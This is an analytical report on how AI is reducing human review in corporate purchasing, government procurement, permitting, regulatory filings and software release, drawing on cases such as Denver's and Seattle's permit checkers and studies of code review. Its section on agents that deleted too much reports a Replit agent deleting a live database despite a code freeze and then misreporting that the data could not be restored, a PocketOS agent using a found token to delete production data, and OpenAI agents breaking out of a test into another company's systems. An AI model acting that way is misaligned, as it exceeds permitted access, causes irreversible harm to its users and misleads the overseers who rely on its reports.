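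Cost pressure is easier to document. Maersk told its buyers to consider electronic auctions in 2009, when the shipping industry was in trouble, and set each of them a yearly target. The Mexican food company Grupo Herdez turned to auctions during the COVID-19 crisis. In February 2026, with freight rates falling, Maersk announced 1,000 job cuts and a sharp focus on productivity that included AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maersk Sees Solid Demand, Capacity Overhang Risks* (2026). The announcement did not single out purchasing. Competition adds to cost pressure by helping push freight rates down, but cost-cutting alone doesn't prove that rivals' software played any role.

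A company can also remove approvals as it comes to trust an agent, even without competitive pressure. According to Keil, no customer starts with a fully autonomous negotiator. At first, Lio's agent proposes each move and a person confirms it. As the customer gains confidence, it lets the agent act alone on purchases of a few thousand dollars, then tens of thousands and eventually hundreds of thousands. Karnofsky predicted much the same for tool AI. For supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, Lio keeps engineers in the process.

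Negotiation software seems to spread from buyers to their suppliers. Pactum's chief executive, Martin Rand, told FreightWaves that big trucking companies which had negotiated with Maersk's bot asked for one of their own, so that their staff wouldn't have to negotiate by hand. This is an anecdote from someone selling the software, but it describes the mechanism that Critch's production web story depends on, in which automation pays better once trading partners have automated too.

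Amdahl's law implies that human approval limits how much time faster negotiation can save. A manager's one-day review adds 9% to an 11-day negotiation like those in Walmart's trial, but it takes up nearly all the time if two agents settle the terms in a minute.

Competition among vendors of these tools may matter more than competition among their customers. If one vendor advertises purchasing without approval, others have a reason to offer it too. After AWS added AI explanations of software prices in August 2026, an analyst quoted in Network World's *AWS targets AI cost concerns with new Marketplace Insights tool* predicted that Microsoft's and Google's marketplaces would face pressure to follow. His prediction was about a research feature, not purchasing without approval.

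Rivals can also respond in opposite ways. In October 2026 Walmart announced that shoppers could let outside AI agents buy from it, either with approval of every purchase or up to a limit such as $50 or $200. Amazon blocks such agents while promoting its own buying agent, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. These are consumer purchases, and the two companies disagree mostly about whose agent does the shopping.

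### Governments

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. He said the ministries would gradually hand over all tender decisions to Diella. At the time, Diella was an assistant on the government's online portal that helped citizens obtain documents, and it had no part in awarding contracts.

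The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so authority stayed with a person. Rama's government did not explain at the announcement which officials would examine Diella's decisions. Even if a system scored every bid impartially, an official could still corrupt the process earlier by writing a tender's requirements so that only one company meets them.

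American federal agencies have adopted AI mostly for drafting, and a contracting officer still awards the contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, opened a service called USAi in August 2025 that lets agencies try language models from several companies. In early 2023 the Defense Department was testing Acqbot, a tool that helps write contract documents with a person involved at each step. In December 2025 it gave its staff a general AI service, GenAI.mil, which can also draft text for a tender.

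Governments also use software to add checks. The GSA's Solicitation Review Tool scans published federal tenders and predicts whether they include the required terms on access for disabled people. In 2018, the anti-corruption group Transparency International Ukraine introduced software that learned from experts' judgments of past tenders and flags suspicious new ones for citizens' groups to investigate. Neither tool awards or cancels anything, and officials and watchdogs can still find bad tenders that the software misses.

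In 2025, an engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, wrote a program that used language models to pick out contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The news organisation ProPublica reported in June that the program had marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". The program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each document and valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

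Formally this was drafting, because the program produced a list and the department's staff decided what to cancel. The department defended the process and said its employees had reviewed the contracts. ProPublica found that at least two dozen of the contracts the program had marked had been cancelled by then. That number alone doesn't show whether the human review worked, since some of those contracts may have deserved cancellation.

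The pressure in this case was political. A presidential order in February 2025 had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the department had no competitor. Albania's stated motive was to fight corruption. Neither case supports the idea that rivalry between states is leading governments to use AI in purchasing, though a ministry that feared a foreign rival might behave differently when buying weapons.

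Losing bidders can also formally challenge a public buyer's decision, which they mostly can't do with a company's. A bidder that loses a US federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to decide, and the agency must usually put the contract on hold in the meantime. Suppose an agency saves ten days by letting software choose the winner without an official's review, and this raises the chance of a protest by 15 percentage points. The expected delay from protests grows by up to 15 days, so dropping the review could lose more time than it saves. In the European Union, a public buyer must normally wait at least ten days between announcing the winner of a larger contract and signing it, so that losing bidders can object.

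A private company can sign with whichever supplier its AI agent selects, and the losing bidders have no general right to an explanation. Public buyers have a stronger reason to keep someone who can defend each award, because they may have to justify it to an auditor or a court. This protection is weaker when a contract has only one bidder. No competitor has lost business and has reason to protest, so an overpriced contract may go unchallenged until an auditor finds it.

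Protests also protect bidders better than they protect existing suppliers. The US government can generally cancel federal contracts for its own convenience, and a supplier that loses its contract this way can usually claim certain costs but cannot force the work to continue. At Veterans Affairs, this left the department's own staff as the main check on the program's list.

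## AI in permit offices, permit applications and regulatory filings

A company can drop its own review of a purchase, but not a permit office's review of its application. It can only automate its own part of the process and press the office to speed up the rest.

Most permits have six parts. For the solvent plant, somebody first researches the site and the rules, and might find that the hall stands on a flood plain. The company then writes an application. An officer checks that it is complete, specialists review the technical content, neighbours may comment, and an official decides. AI has reached these parts unevenly:

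| Part | What AI does for applicants and the public | What AI does for the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Searches rules and environmental data | Finds earlier reviews of similar projects |
| Application | Drafts text and flags missing documents | Writes first drafts where the agency prepares the review itself |
| Completeness check | Checks the file before submission | Gives staff a report on the file |
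| Technical review | Compares plans with the simpler code rules | Suggests a pass or a fail, which staff confirm |
| Public comment | Drafts objections | Sorts and summarises comments |
| Decision | Nothing | Almost nothing, apart from some rooftop solar permits |

Nearly all of this is drafting, the lowest of the four levels of delegation.

### Denver's checker

Denver receives close to 1,000 permit applications a month and accepts about 38% of them without asking for changes, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract* (2026). In November 2026 the city launched a tool that checks an application before the applicant submits it. The tool is called StartSmart and runs on software called CivCheck, according to ColoradoBiz's *Denver launches AI tool to speed permit application review*. Route Fifty's *Denver launches AI platform to boost permitting efficiency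 and housing development* (2026) reports that the applicant uploads the plans, and the software fills in a form and flags what looks wrong or missing. City staff then review the application as before, but they also receive a report from the software.

The city wants 80% of applications to pass the first round. If every submission had the same chance of passing, an average application would need 2.6 submissions at the current pass rate of 38% and 1.25 at 80%, so intake staff would have less than half as much to read. The current rate is a little uncertain, because officials and the vendor have also put it at 30%.

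The contract allows the city to spend up to $4.6 million over five years, which is $920,000 a year or about $77 per application. Robert Peek, who manages the project, told a council committee that saving even 5 to 10 minutes per application would be a huge gain for staff. Saving ten minutes on each of 12,000 applications a year would free 2,000 hours, or one full-time employee's time. If an intake review takes half an hour, reaching the 80% target would free about 8,300 hours a year, or four employees' time. $920,000 a year is still a lot for that, so to justify the price, the tool probably also has to save technical reviewers' time or benefit applicants enough by shortening their wait.

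Colorado Politics' *Denver approves $4.6M AI-powered permit review contract* (2026) reports that council member Sarah Parady said the money could have gone to staff instead. The planning department had just gone from 310 budgeted posts to 251. The council approved the contract ten to one, and the member who voted against it doubted that the software could reliably interpret complicated codes.

Approval times in Denver had already fallen sharply before the tool went live. Major residential projects then averaged 160 days, over three months less than in April, according to CBS Colorado's *Denver may have solved its permitting application issues by integrating AI technology*. Large residential projects had averaged 297 days in the year to March 2025, according to The Real Deal's *Denver opening office to fight too hard to build rep* (2025). The city began setting up the software in April 2026,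 but applicants got no results from it until November, so it is very unlikely to have caused the drop.

Other changes are more likely causes. In April 2025 the mayor created a central permitting office and promised a decision within 180 days, with refunds of up to $10,000 for some applicants if the city missed the deadline. The time the city held applications for houses and duplexes had fallen by roughly 45% since 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America’s Housing Permits*. Fewer applications could also have helped.

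If the average falls to 130 days next year, the tool may therefore account for little of the drop. A better test would compare the permit types the tool covers with those it doesn't. Parady asked the city to check the results after a year.

Some of the publicity also deserves less weight. CBS Colorado illustrates the old delays with Julia Richman, a resident who waited from March to October before anyone looked at her application. Denver7's *Woman who faced months-long wait with Denver permitting now part of company* reports that her wait was in 2022 and that she is now a vice president at Clariti, which owns CivCheck.

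### What Seattle measured

Peek told the committee that the tool was not experimental. He listed Seattle among the cities already using such tools and cited 99% agreement with reviewers. Seattle's own test of CivCheck, the most careful public evaluation of the software so far, produced lower figures.

In the first half of the test described in the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, the vendor's employees ran 29 old applications through the software. City staff had originally given 90 reasons for sending these applications back, including 35 that the software was not set up to check. The software caught 48 of the other 55, which is the 87% that the city reports. It caught 53% of all 90.

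The software also required a terrain survey in four cases where staff had waived it. In one, the site had steep slopes, but all the work was inside an existing basement. The officer asked the geotechnical team, who agreed that the survey was unnecessary.

The second half covered plan review, where specialists compare a design with the building and land-use codes. Reviewers examined 57 live applications in the normal way, then looked at the software's results on 1,262 checks and agreed with 91.7% of them. In 1.9% of checks the software flagged something the reviewer accepted, and in 6.4% it passed something the reviewer wanted corrected.

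That 6.4% comes to about 81 missed corrections, or 1.4 per application. They do no harm if a reviewer still reads the plans. If the city relied on the software alone, the average small house would be approved with one or two faults that a person would have caught, and some of these codes protect lives.

The time savings are projections, because no applicant used the software during the test. The city calculated that if applicants had fixed every error the software found, the median time to pass intake would have fallen from 54.5 days to 29. If the software could make all the intake checks, the median would have fallen to 8 days. Stateline's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) reports the halving of intake time as a result of the pilot, which makes it sound as if applicants experienced it.

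Plan review would speed up much less, from 161 days to 146 with the checks in the pilot. About six teams review a plan at the same time, and the round ends only when the slowest team finishes, so speeding up the others doesn't shorten it.

The report recommends a further trial that would be voluntary for applicants, with the software checking only for completeness. It says the city would also have to state its requirements more clearly, because some were too ambiguous to turn into rules for a computer. Clearer requirements help even without AI, and the City of Seattle's *Modernizing Seattle’s Permitting Process* credits better guides, help videos and procedures with raising first-review approvals for drainage from 1% to more than 20%.

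### Honolulu, Los Angeles and smaller trials

In Honolulu, live permit applications for houses and duplexes needed 1.4 rounds of review instead of 3.4, and 7.7 corrections instead of 23.5, when the plans went through CivCheck. The average time in the city's process fell from 73 days to 32.5. Stateline got these figures from the city and the vendor.

The comparison probably overstates the software's effect, since applicants careful enough to use a voluntary checker are likely to submit better plans anyway. On 1 September 2026 the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting made the check compulsory for eligible residential permits. If the average for all such applicants now settles near 1.4 rounds, the software caused most of the earlier gap, but if it settles near 2.5, much of that gap came from who chose to use the checker.

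Honolulu also replaced its whole permit system in August 2025, which makes the citywide trend hard to interpret. The city approved 809 building permits in the new system's first two months, down from 2,463 in the same period a year earlier, according to Civil Beat's *Honolulu permit director blames delays in new system on growing pains* (2025). Permitting then improved, and the median wait from August to April was 2.5 months, 40% less than a year before, according to a Civil Beat review carried by Newsday.

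Honolulu's earlier experience shows that speeding up one stage may do little to shorten the whole process. By late 2024 the city had cut its code review of residential plans from six months or more to nine days, mostly through training, hiring and new procedures. Yet the median residential applicant who picked up a permit that year had waited around 288 days, and News From The States reports that the overall median was the worst on record. This may be partly because an office clearing its backlog issues many old permits, which raises the measured wait. Some of the wait is also outside the city's control, and its permitting director estimates that applicants account for at least half of the process.

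The January 2025 fires put pressure on Los Angeles to issue permits faster. Governor Gavin Newsom said local permitting was too slow for the scale of the rebuilding, and charities helped supply Archistar's software free of charge, according to Cal OES's *Governor Newsom announces launch of new AI tool*. LA County began with a narrow pilot that checked plans for burned single-family homes against zoning rules (LA County, 2025). By January 2026 the software covered more, including stairways and smoke alarms, but not structural calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans, according to LA County's *Rebuilding Together Workshop* (2026).

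Archistar's staff also review every plan, as Gordon (2025) explains on the company's website. Some of the human labour has therefore moved from the permit office to the vendor, and the results reflect the work of both the software and the vendor's staff. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *The Work Before the Work* repeats the claim that cities using the tool have 55% fewer review cycles and 81% fewer resubmissions, but cites only the vendor.

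Other trials have produced less evidence. The City of Bellevue (2026), near Seattle, advertises that complete first submissions have risen from 22% to 67% "today", but the figure comes from running 276 permits from 2025 back through the software. Seattle DJC's *Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits* reports that Everett, also near Seattle, is expanding a pilot. Everett has not published results. Route Fifty's *California cities turn to AI to streamline permitting* (2025) reports that Lancaster and San Jose announced similar checkers within days of each other in 2025.

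### Permits that no officer reads

Staff decide permit applications, except in rooftop solar. In places that have adopted SolarAPP+, the software checks an installer's design for a standard home system against fixed rules and can issue the permit immediately. A person reviews unusual designs, and an inspector still visits after the installation.

The software that can approve simple permits without an officer follows rules and needs no language model. It has been available across the United States since 2021, but adoption in Colorado has been gradual and remains limited, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Modernizing Permitting to Lower Housing and Construction Costs*. If competition between towns were pushing officers out of permit decisions, the effect should have appeared first in rooftop solar, where permits are numerous and similar and an inspector can catch most mistakes.

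### Federal environmental reviews

In a federal environmental review under NEPA, the agency that decides on a project is also responsible for the document that describes its effects. The same office can therefore draft and check the document, unlike with a building permit.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which helped build the drafting test DraftNEPABench, also runs PermitAI, a set of tools for this work. The oldest, SearchNEPA, finds and summarises past reviews. PNNL says it has more than 600 users in five departments and agencies. WriteNEPA writes a first draft for an expert to correct. PermitCE helps with *categorical exclusions*, the short route for types of project that normally have no significant effect. PermitLex searches 857 court decisions, and CommentNEPA sorts letters from the public. Most of these tools are still test versions, open only to federal staff.

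NEPA-MCP is a tool that connects an AI agent to more than 20 sources of federal data on matters such as wetlands, floodplains and endangered species. Because it is open source, a developer's agent can consult the same data as the agency's agent.

The measured savings are mostly in sorting. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center reports a case from the engineering company Jacobs in which four people would have needed four weeks to organise 2,600 public comments on a project. With AI, the work took four hours to prepare and another hour or two to run. According to the Center, the first of the four weeks was normally spent proposing category names before anyone had properly read a comment.

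Four people working for four weeks put in about 640 hours, or 15 minutes per comment. With the software, they can either read every sorted comment or read only the summaries. If they spend three minutes on each comment, they need 130 hours and may well understand the comments better than before. Reading only the summaries saves nearly all of the 640 hours, but a resident's description of one particular culvert may then have no effect.

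The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, a conservation group, argues that public comments should not be treated as data points, because they are one of the few ways residents and Tribes can contribute directly to a federal decision. It also fears that software trained to reuse old reviews will repeat their faults, such as weak treatment of hunting and fishing for food. At a PNNL webinar, the presenters acknowledged that the system did not track whether a court had found a past review inadequate.

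PNNL's tools address part of this. PermitLex now extracts the faults that courts found and links them to the original documents where SearchNEPA has them. *PermitAI* says that the software does a first sort of comments so that experts can start on the substance as soon as letters arrive, and that it supports their decisions without replacing them. Staff can move comments between categories and regenerate the summaries.

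That answer is weaker for Tribal consultation. PNNL lists Tribal leaders among the people whose comments the software sorts, alongside industry and the general public. But federal agencies owe recognised Tribes consultation between governments, and sorting their written comments doesn't amount to that. Software could still help agencies track whom they must consult, when, and about what. A lawyer from the Native American Rights Fund told a 2026 conference that agencies often lack any system for doing this.

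Invented citations are a further risk. The best-known American example is the White House's May 2025 report on children's health, in which the news outlet NOTUS found seven references to studies that did not appear to exist. No permit depended on that report, but environmental reviews are vulnerable to the same problem because they may contain hundreds of references that few readers look up. PermitAI includes a citation checker, PermitReg, but it compares only references to laws and regulations with official sources, so it would not detect an invented scientific source such as a bird survey.

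The US Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for work in rivers and wetlands, is receiving $7.1 million for a system that links the steps of its environmental reviews and automates routine ones. The Corps expects to save more than 42,000 hours a year, equal to 21 full-time employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026). If an employee costs $150,000 a year, the system would pay for itself in a little over two years. But the expected savings are a forecast made before the system exists, and saved hours shorten an applicant's wait only if they come from the slowest step.

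The same programme gives the Coast Guard $4.8 million for a new bridge permit system, because staff now copy applicants' answers by hand and make mistakes. A third agency, which deals with telecommunications, hopes to cut three to 60 days from its shorter environmental assessments, a wide range that suggests nobody yet knows how much time will be saved.

Emily Domenech, who directs the federal council paying for these tools, says they replace mundane tasks such as copying between spreadsheets, and that staff reviews will stay. She also hopes staff will increasingly check an AI system's work instead of doing everything from scratch. Checking an assessment is a different job from writing one, because the checker has to notice if the draft doesn't mention flooding, whereas the writer has to find out whether the site floods.

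### Drug applications and nuclear licences

Drug companies have gone furthest in using AI to write regulatory filings. A clinical study report describes how a drug trial was run and what it found, and one application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may contain dozens of them. Anthropic says that the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk uses Claude to draft these reports in ten minutes instead of more than ten weeks. McKinsey, a consultancy, says that a similar tool it built with Merck cut the time for a first draft from 180 hours to 80 and halved the number of errors. The ten minutes is probably only the time the software runs, while the 80 hours include people's work on the draft.

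Companies have a strong reason to hurry, because a drug's patent runs out whether or not the drug is on sale. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development estimated in 2024 that a day's delay costs about $500,000 in lost sales. At that rate, saving two weeks on the last report before an application would be worth about $7 million. Faster drafting would not shorten the FDA's review, however. The agency normally aims to decide on a new drug within ten months of accepting the file, or six for a priority drug.

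The FDA gave all staff its own AI assistant, Elsa, in June 2025 for tasks such as summarising side-effect reports and comparing labels. A reviewer in an earlier pilot said that Elsa let him do some tasks in minutes that used to take three days, but we can't infer from this how much shorter a whole review became. In July 2025 several FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies. The agency replied that using it was voluntary. In December the agency added optional tools that carry out several steps in a row with human oversight.

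A tool that sometimes invents studies is useful only where checking an answer is quicker than finding it. A reviewer can quickly check a summary against a document they have open, but to be sure whether any earlier trial reported liver damage, for example, they would have to repeat the search.

The FDA has said little about how companies write their applications. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug regulation covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety or effectiveness, but not AI that only helps write the submission.

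Nuclear licensing is at an earlier stage. NuScale's application for its first small reactor design ran to about 12,000 pages, which explains the interest in automating the writing. In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool that uses existing documents to assemble the engineering and safety reports for a licence. It does not perform the safety analysis, and people verify what it produces. The reactor maker Westinghouse has built an AI system on its own technical records and is working with Google to speed up construction. None of these announcements included a measured saving in licensing time.

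The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still reviews every application and issues the licence, but it has less time than it used to. An executive order of May 2025 told it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. If applicants can produce 12,000 pages more cheaply and the commission has to read them faster, it will probably want its own software.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, objects that a nuclear licence comes from reasoning about safety, so a company that generates the documents with AI may skip the reasoning. If software had compiled the solvent plant's inventory of hazardous substances, the filing would have been just as accurate, but the plant's safety engineer might never have noticed that the hall would hold too much solvent. The argument is weaker for the many pages that repeat a site description from an earlier filing, because engineers weren't learning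 anything from writing them.

### When both sides use AI

In Denver, permit applicants and the city's reviewers use the same program, CivCheck. Applicants use it to check their plans, and it then prepares the report that the city's reviewer reads. If CivCheck misses a fault in a stairway, the applicant won't fix it and the report won't mention it. The reviewer can still find the fault in the drawings, but has less reason to check the stairway.

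Something similar could happen with drugs. When it launched, Elsa reportedly ran on Claude, the same family of models that Novo Nordisk used for drafting. There is no evidence that this overlap let an error through.

More errors can get through when a permit office and its applicants use software with the same weakness. Suppose drafting software leaves a required survey out of 5% of applications. A reviewer who works independently and catches four in five of these omissions lets 1% of applications through without the survey. If the office relies on software that shares the weakness and catches only one in five, 4% get through. An office can reduce this risk by using a different model from its applicants, or by having staff review some files without seeing the software's report. During Seattle's test, reviewers finished their own review before they looked at the software's verdicts.

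Members of the public can use AI too. In Britain, a service called Objector offers residents planning objections based on official policy for £45. Campaigners for more housing have warned of an arms race in which AI both writes the objections and sorts them. Generated objections could easily mislead a planning office that counts them, but would be less likely to mislead one that reads them for new facts, since a hundred generated letters may contain only three different points, which sorting software can find quickly.

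There is little evidence that AI has increased the number of applications. The closest evidence comes from St. Louis, which moved permit applications online in February 2026, a change that didn't involve AI. Applications rose by 25% in March and April. The City of St. Louis' *Building Division Data* attributes the increase to online filing and suggests that it added to delays, though construction also picks up in spring. If online filing did increase applications, AI that fills in the forms might increase them more.

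A pre-submission checker counteracts this effect by reducing resubmissions. At Denver's present pass rate, 1,000 new applications a month produce about 2,630 submissions. If the city reaches 80%, new applications could double and staff would still have slightly fewer submissions to read than today. Staff are worse off where AI lengthens applications without making them more complete, which seems likelier for environmental reviews and reactor licences than for a garage.

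Faster replies from applicants can also shift the delay to the permit office. Where applicants cause half the wait, as in Honolulu, software that answers a reviewer's questions overnight returns the file to the office's queue weeks earlier. The office then accounts for a larger share of the wait and looks slower, even if it has changed nothing.

### Where the pressure comes from

Cities mostly cite housing shortages and a lack of staff as reasons for these projects. Denver, for example, had its 180-day promise to keep and 59 fewer planning posts. A study of Los Angeles in the *Journal of Urban Economics*, described by Stateline, estimates that approving apartment buildings 25% faster could have raised the rate of housing production by almost 24%. A new federal fund also provides $200 million a year for local efforts to speed up permitting.

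Officials in Denver and Honolulu talked about backlogs rather than losing builders to other cities. Rivalry between cities may still matter indirectly. Peek supported his case for CivCheck with results from other cities, some of them from trials, such as Seattle's. This resembles the copying that Hendrycks describes, in which managers adopt what seems to work elsewhere, though the tool that spread in this case leaves the officer in place.

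The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled *Winning the Race*, recommends extending PermitAI to more agencies so that data centres, chip factories and power plants can be built sooner, and presents this as part of a contest with China. It is the clearest case in purchasing or permitting of a government automating a human step because of competition with another country. So far the automated work has been searching and drafting, and officials still make the decisions.

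Deadlines could do more to weaken the checks themselves. A 2023 law gives agencies two years to complete a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced emergency procedures that allow about 28 days for a full statement on some energy projects. In the Jacobs example, sorting 2,600 comments by hand took four weeks, so an agency that received as many comments under the 28-day limit would have to use software, spend less time reading, or both.

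A deadline doesn't always have that effect, because an office can miss it. Honolulu promised a 90-day route for certain affordable apartment buildings, but the Hawaii Free Press (2026) reports median times of 518 to 1,000 days for the older groups of applications. Denver's promise included a refund, which gave the city a reason to meet its deadline.

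## AI in releasing, installing and operating finished designs

Once the solvent plant has its permits, people still have to assemble it and start it up. Software needs no physical installation, so AI agents have come closer to putting finished software designs into service themselves.

A developer usually writes a software change and runs automatic tests on it. A colleague then reviews it as a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can read and comment on before someone merges it into the shared code. The company releases the merged code to *production*, the live system that customers use. Staff monitor the result and *roll back* to the previous version if something breaks.

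Agents now write most of the code at some companies, including Anthropic. Testing and release already ran largely on automatic rules before language models existed. Review was the stage where a person normally read each change, and agents are now starting to do that too.

### A company that asked for twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

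Only part of the increase is clearly due to AI. He et al. compared developers with colleagues in the same months and estimated the effect of AI at 1.46 times by April 2026. Stricter methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The change in review is easier to see:

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
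| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 a year later. People reviewed roughly 211 of those, up from 89, and commented on about 65, up from 39. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

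Many of the remaining reviews may be nominal. The typical reviewer's approvals without comment doubled, while reviews with a comment stayed at about three a month. But an approval without comment can also mean that the reviewer read the change and found nothing wrong, and about half of all pull requests already got one before the target.

Careful review did not become faster. The slowest tenth of changes that got a commented review took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the increase in volume, and more than 73 hours in 2026. The company reduced its overall delays by sending fewer changes through careful review. Late in the period, it began using AI review and automatic approval for some changes, which is bounded autonomy.

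He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures should have risen if the unread changes had been full of obvious faults. But the study had no data on outages, and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause problems.

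This is unusually direct evidence of pressure on a human check, but the pressure came from an internal company target that counted merged changes and gave no credit for reading them. He and his co-authors don't report whether a rival prompted the target, and they had no similar company without one for comparison. The company also had unlimited AI tool budgets and many new code repositories, so its output probably rose more than most companies' would.

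### Review elsewhere

Human review has also declined in public code from AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. In early 2024, before its methods detected any AI-written pull requests, another person formally reviewed about half of those from contributors it classes as "fleet operators". That share later fell below 30%, or to 40% counting only repositories active throughout the period. Overall, AI-written changes got less review than others, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

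In another sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Developers with little stake in the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. But many open-source projects have only one or two active maintainers, so a missing review doesn't always mean that a company dropped a review step.

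Studies differ on whether AI-written changes merge faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's, perhaps because they are narrower in scope. At the company with the target, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same developer.

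Using AI to review code does not seem to solve the problem of having too much to review. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% to 46% of developers had AI draft review comments under human control, and 13% to 23% let it post them autonomously. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI review because they had too much to read, but the survey gave no sign that the problem went away afterwards.

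### When people approve every command

An agent that works on a computer can ask its user for approval before running each risky command. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran a trial with 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. The share who stopped it was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

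An automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands. It allows commands it classes as safe, blocks the rest, and prompts the user only if the agent keeps trying. In August 2026 Anthropic made the filter the default on several of its plans, which moved users on those plans from case-by-case approval to bounded autonomy.

The trial is good evidence that frequent approval requests lead people to approve without really checking. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because users get more from an agent that interrupts them less, and the testers may have had less to lose than an engineer working on a live system. Still, a company that replaced this human check with the filter would probably become safer. The comparison doesn't apply to a reviewer who spends an hour reading one change.

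### Three agents that deleted too much

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and had repeated it eleven times. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by hand.

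The second case is disputed. In December 2025 a cost-tracking service at AWS failed in one region. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blames an engineer's misconfigured access controls and says any tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same failure. The two accounts are largely compatible, since the agent could only delete what its permissions allowed. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage.

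In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, found an access token in a file and used it to delete the company's live database at its hosting provider, Railway. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway's Abdelwahab explains that the agent used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

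| Case | Permission the agent had | Missing check | Rule added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Could change the live database | Nothing enforced the freeze except written instructions | Separate live database, with developers moving changes into it by hand |
| AWS | Operator-level rights, according to @IT | Peer review was not mandatory | Mandatory peer review for access to production |
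| PocketOS | Could delete stored data with a token it found | No delay on deletions through the programming interface | 48 hours to undo any deletion |

Amazon and Replit both put a person back into the process, while Railway relied on a delay. These three cases are failures that became public, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents with such rights do damage. They still show that a company can reverse a delegation after an accident, even in a fast-moving market.

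A later dispute at Amazon shows the risk of attributing every outage to AI. Amazon's online shop failed several times in early 2026. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI, when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. It also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

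Several large US banks have limited what their AI agents can access and how long they can run, though they had no such accident themselves. They did so after OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). All the major US banks use agents, and one source said the incident had discouraged adoption of the newest models.

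### The outages of November 2026

Tech outages hit offices, airlines and online banking in November 2026. Microsoft 365 was disrupted for about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November, and a failure at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November also affected other banks. Security experts told Reuters that companies' rush to fix newly discovered flaws was a likely cause (Vicens and Anand, 2026, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*).

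AI has made such flaws much easier to find. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security company Qualys. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated security testing, said that emergency fixes now reach important systems within hours, often without full testing. If he is right, faster discovery is leaving less time to test fixes, and the pressure comes from attackers rather than commercial rivals.

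The link to particular outages is much weaker. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* reports that Microsoft attributed its failure to a hidden software problem that appeared when network traffic changed, and said neither a cyberattack nor an AI agent was involved. The head of the US banking regulator called JPMorgan's failure "an isolated incident". The US director of national intelligence said there was no sign so far of a connection between the outages. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) describes the causes as unclear and mentions airlines only in general terms. Nobody has publicly established that AI wrote, approved or released a faulty patch in any of these cases.

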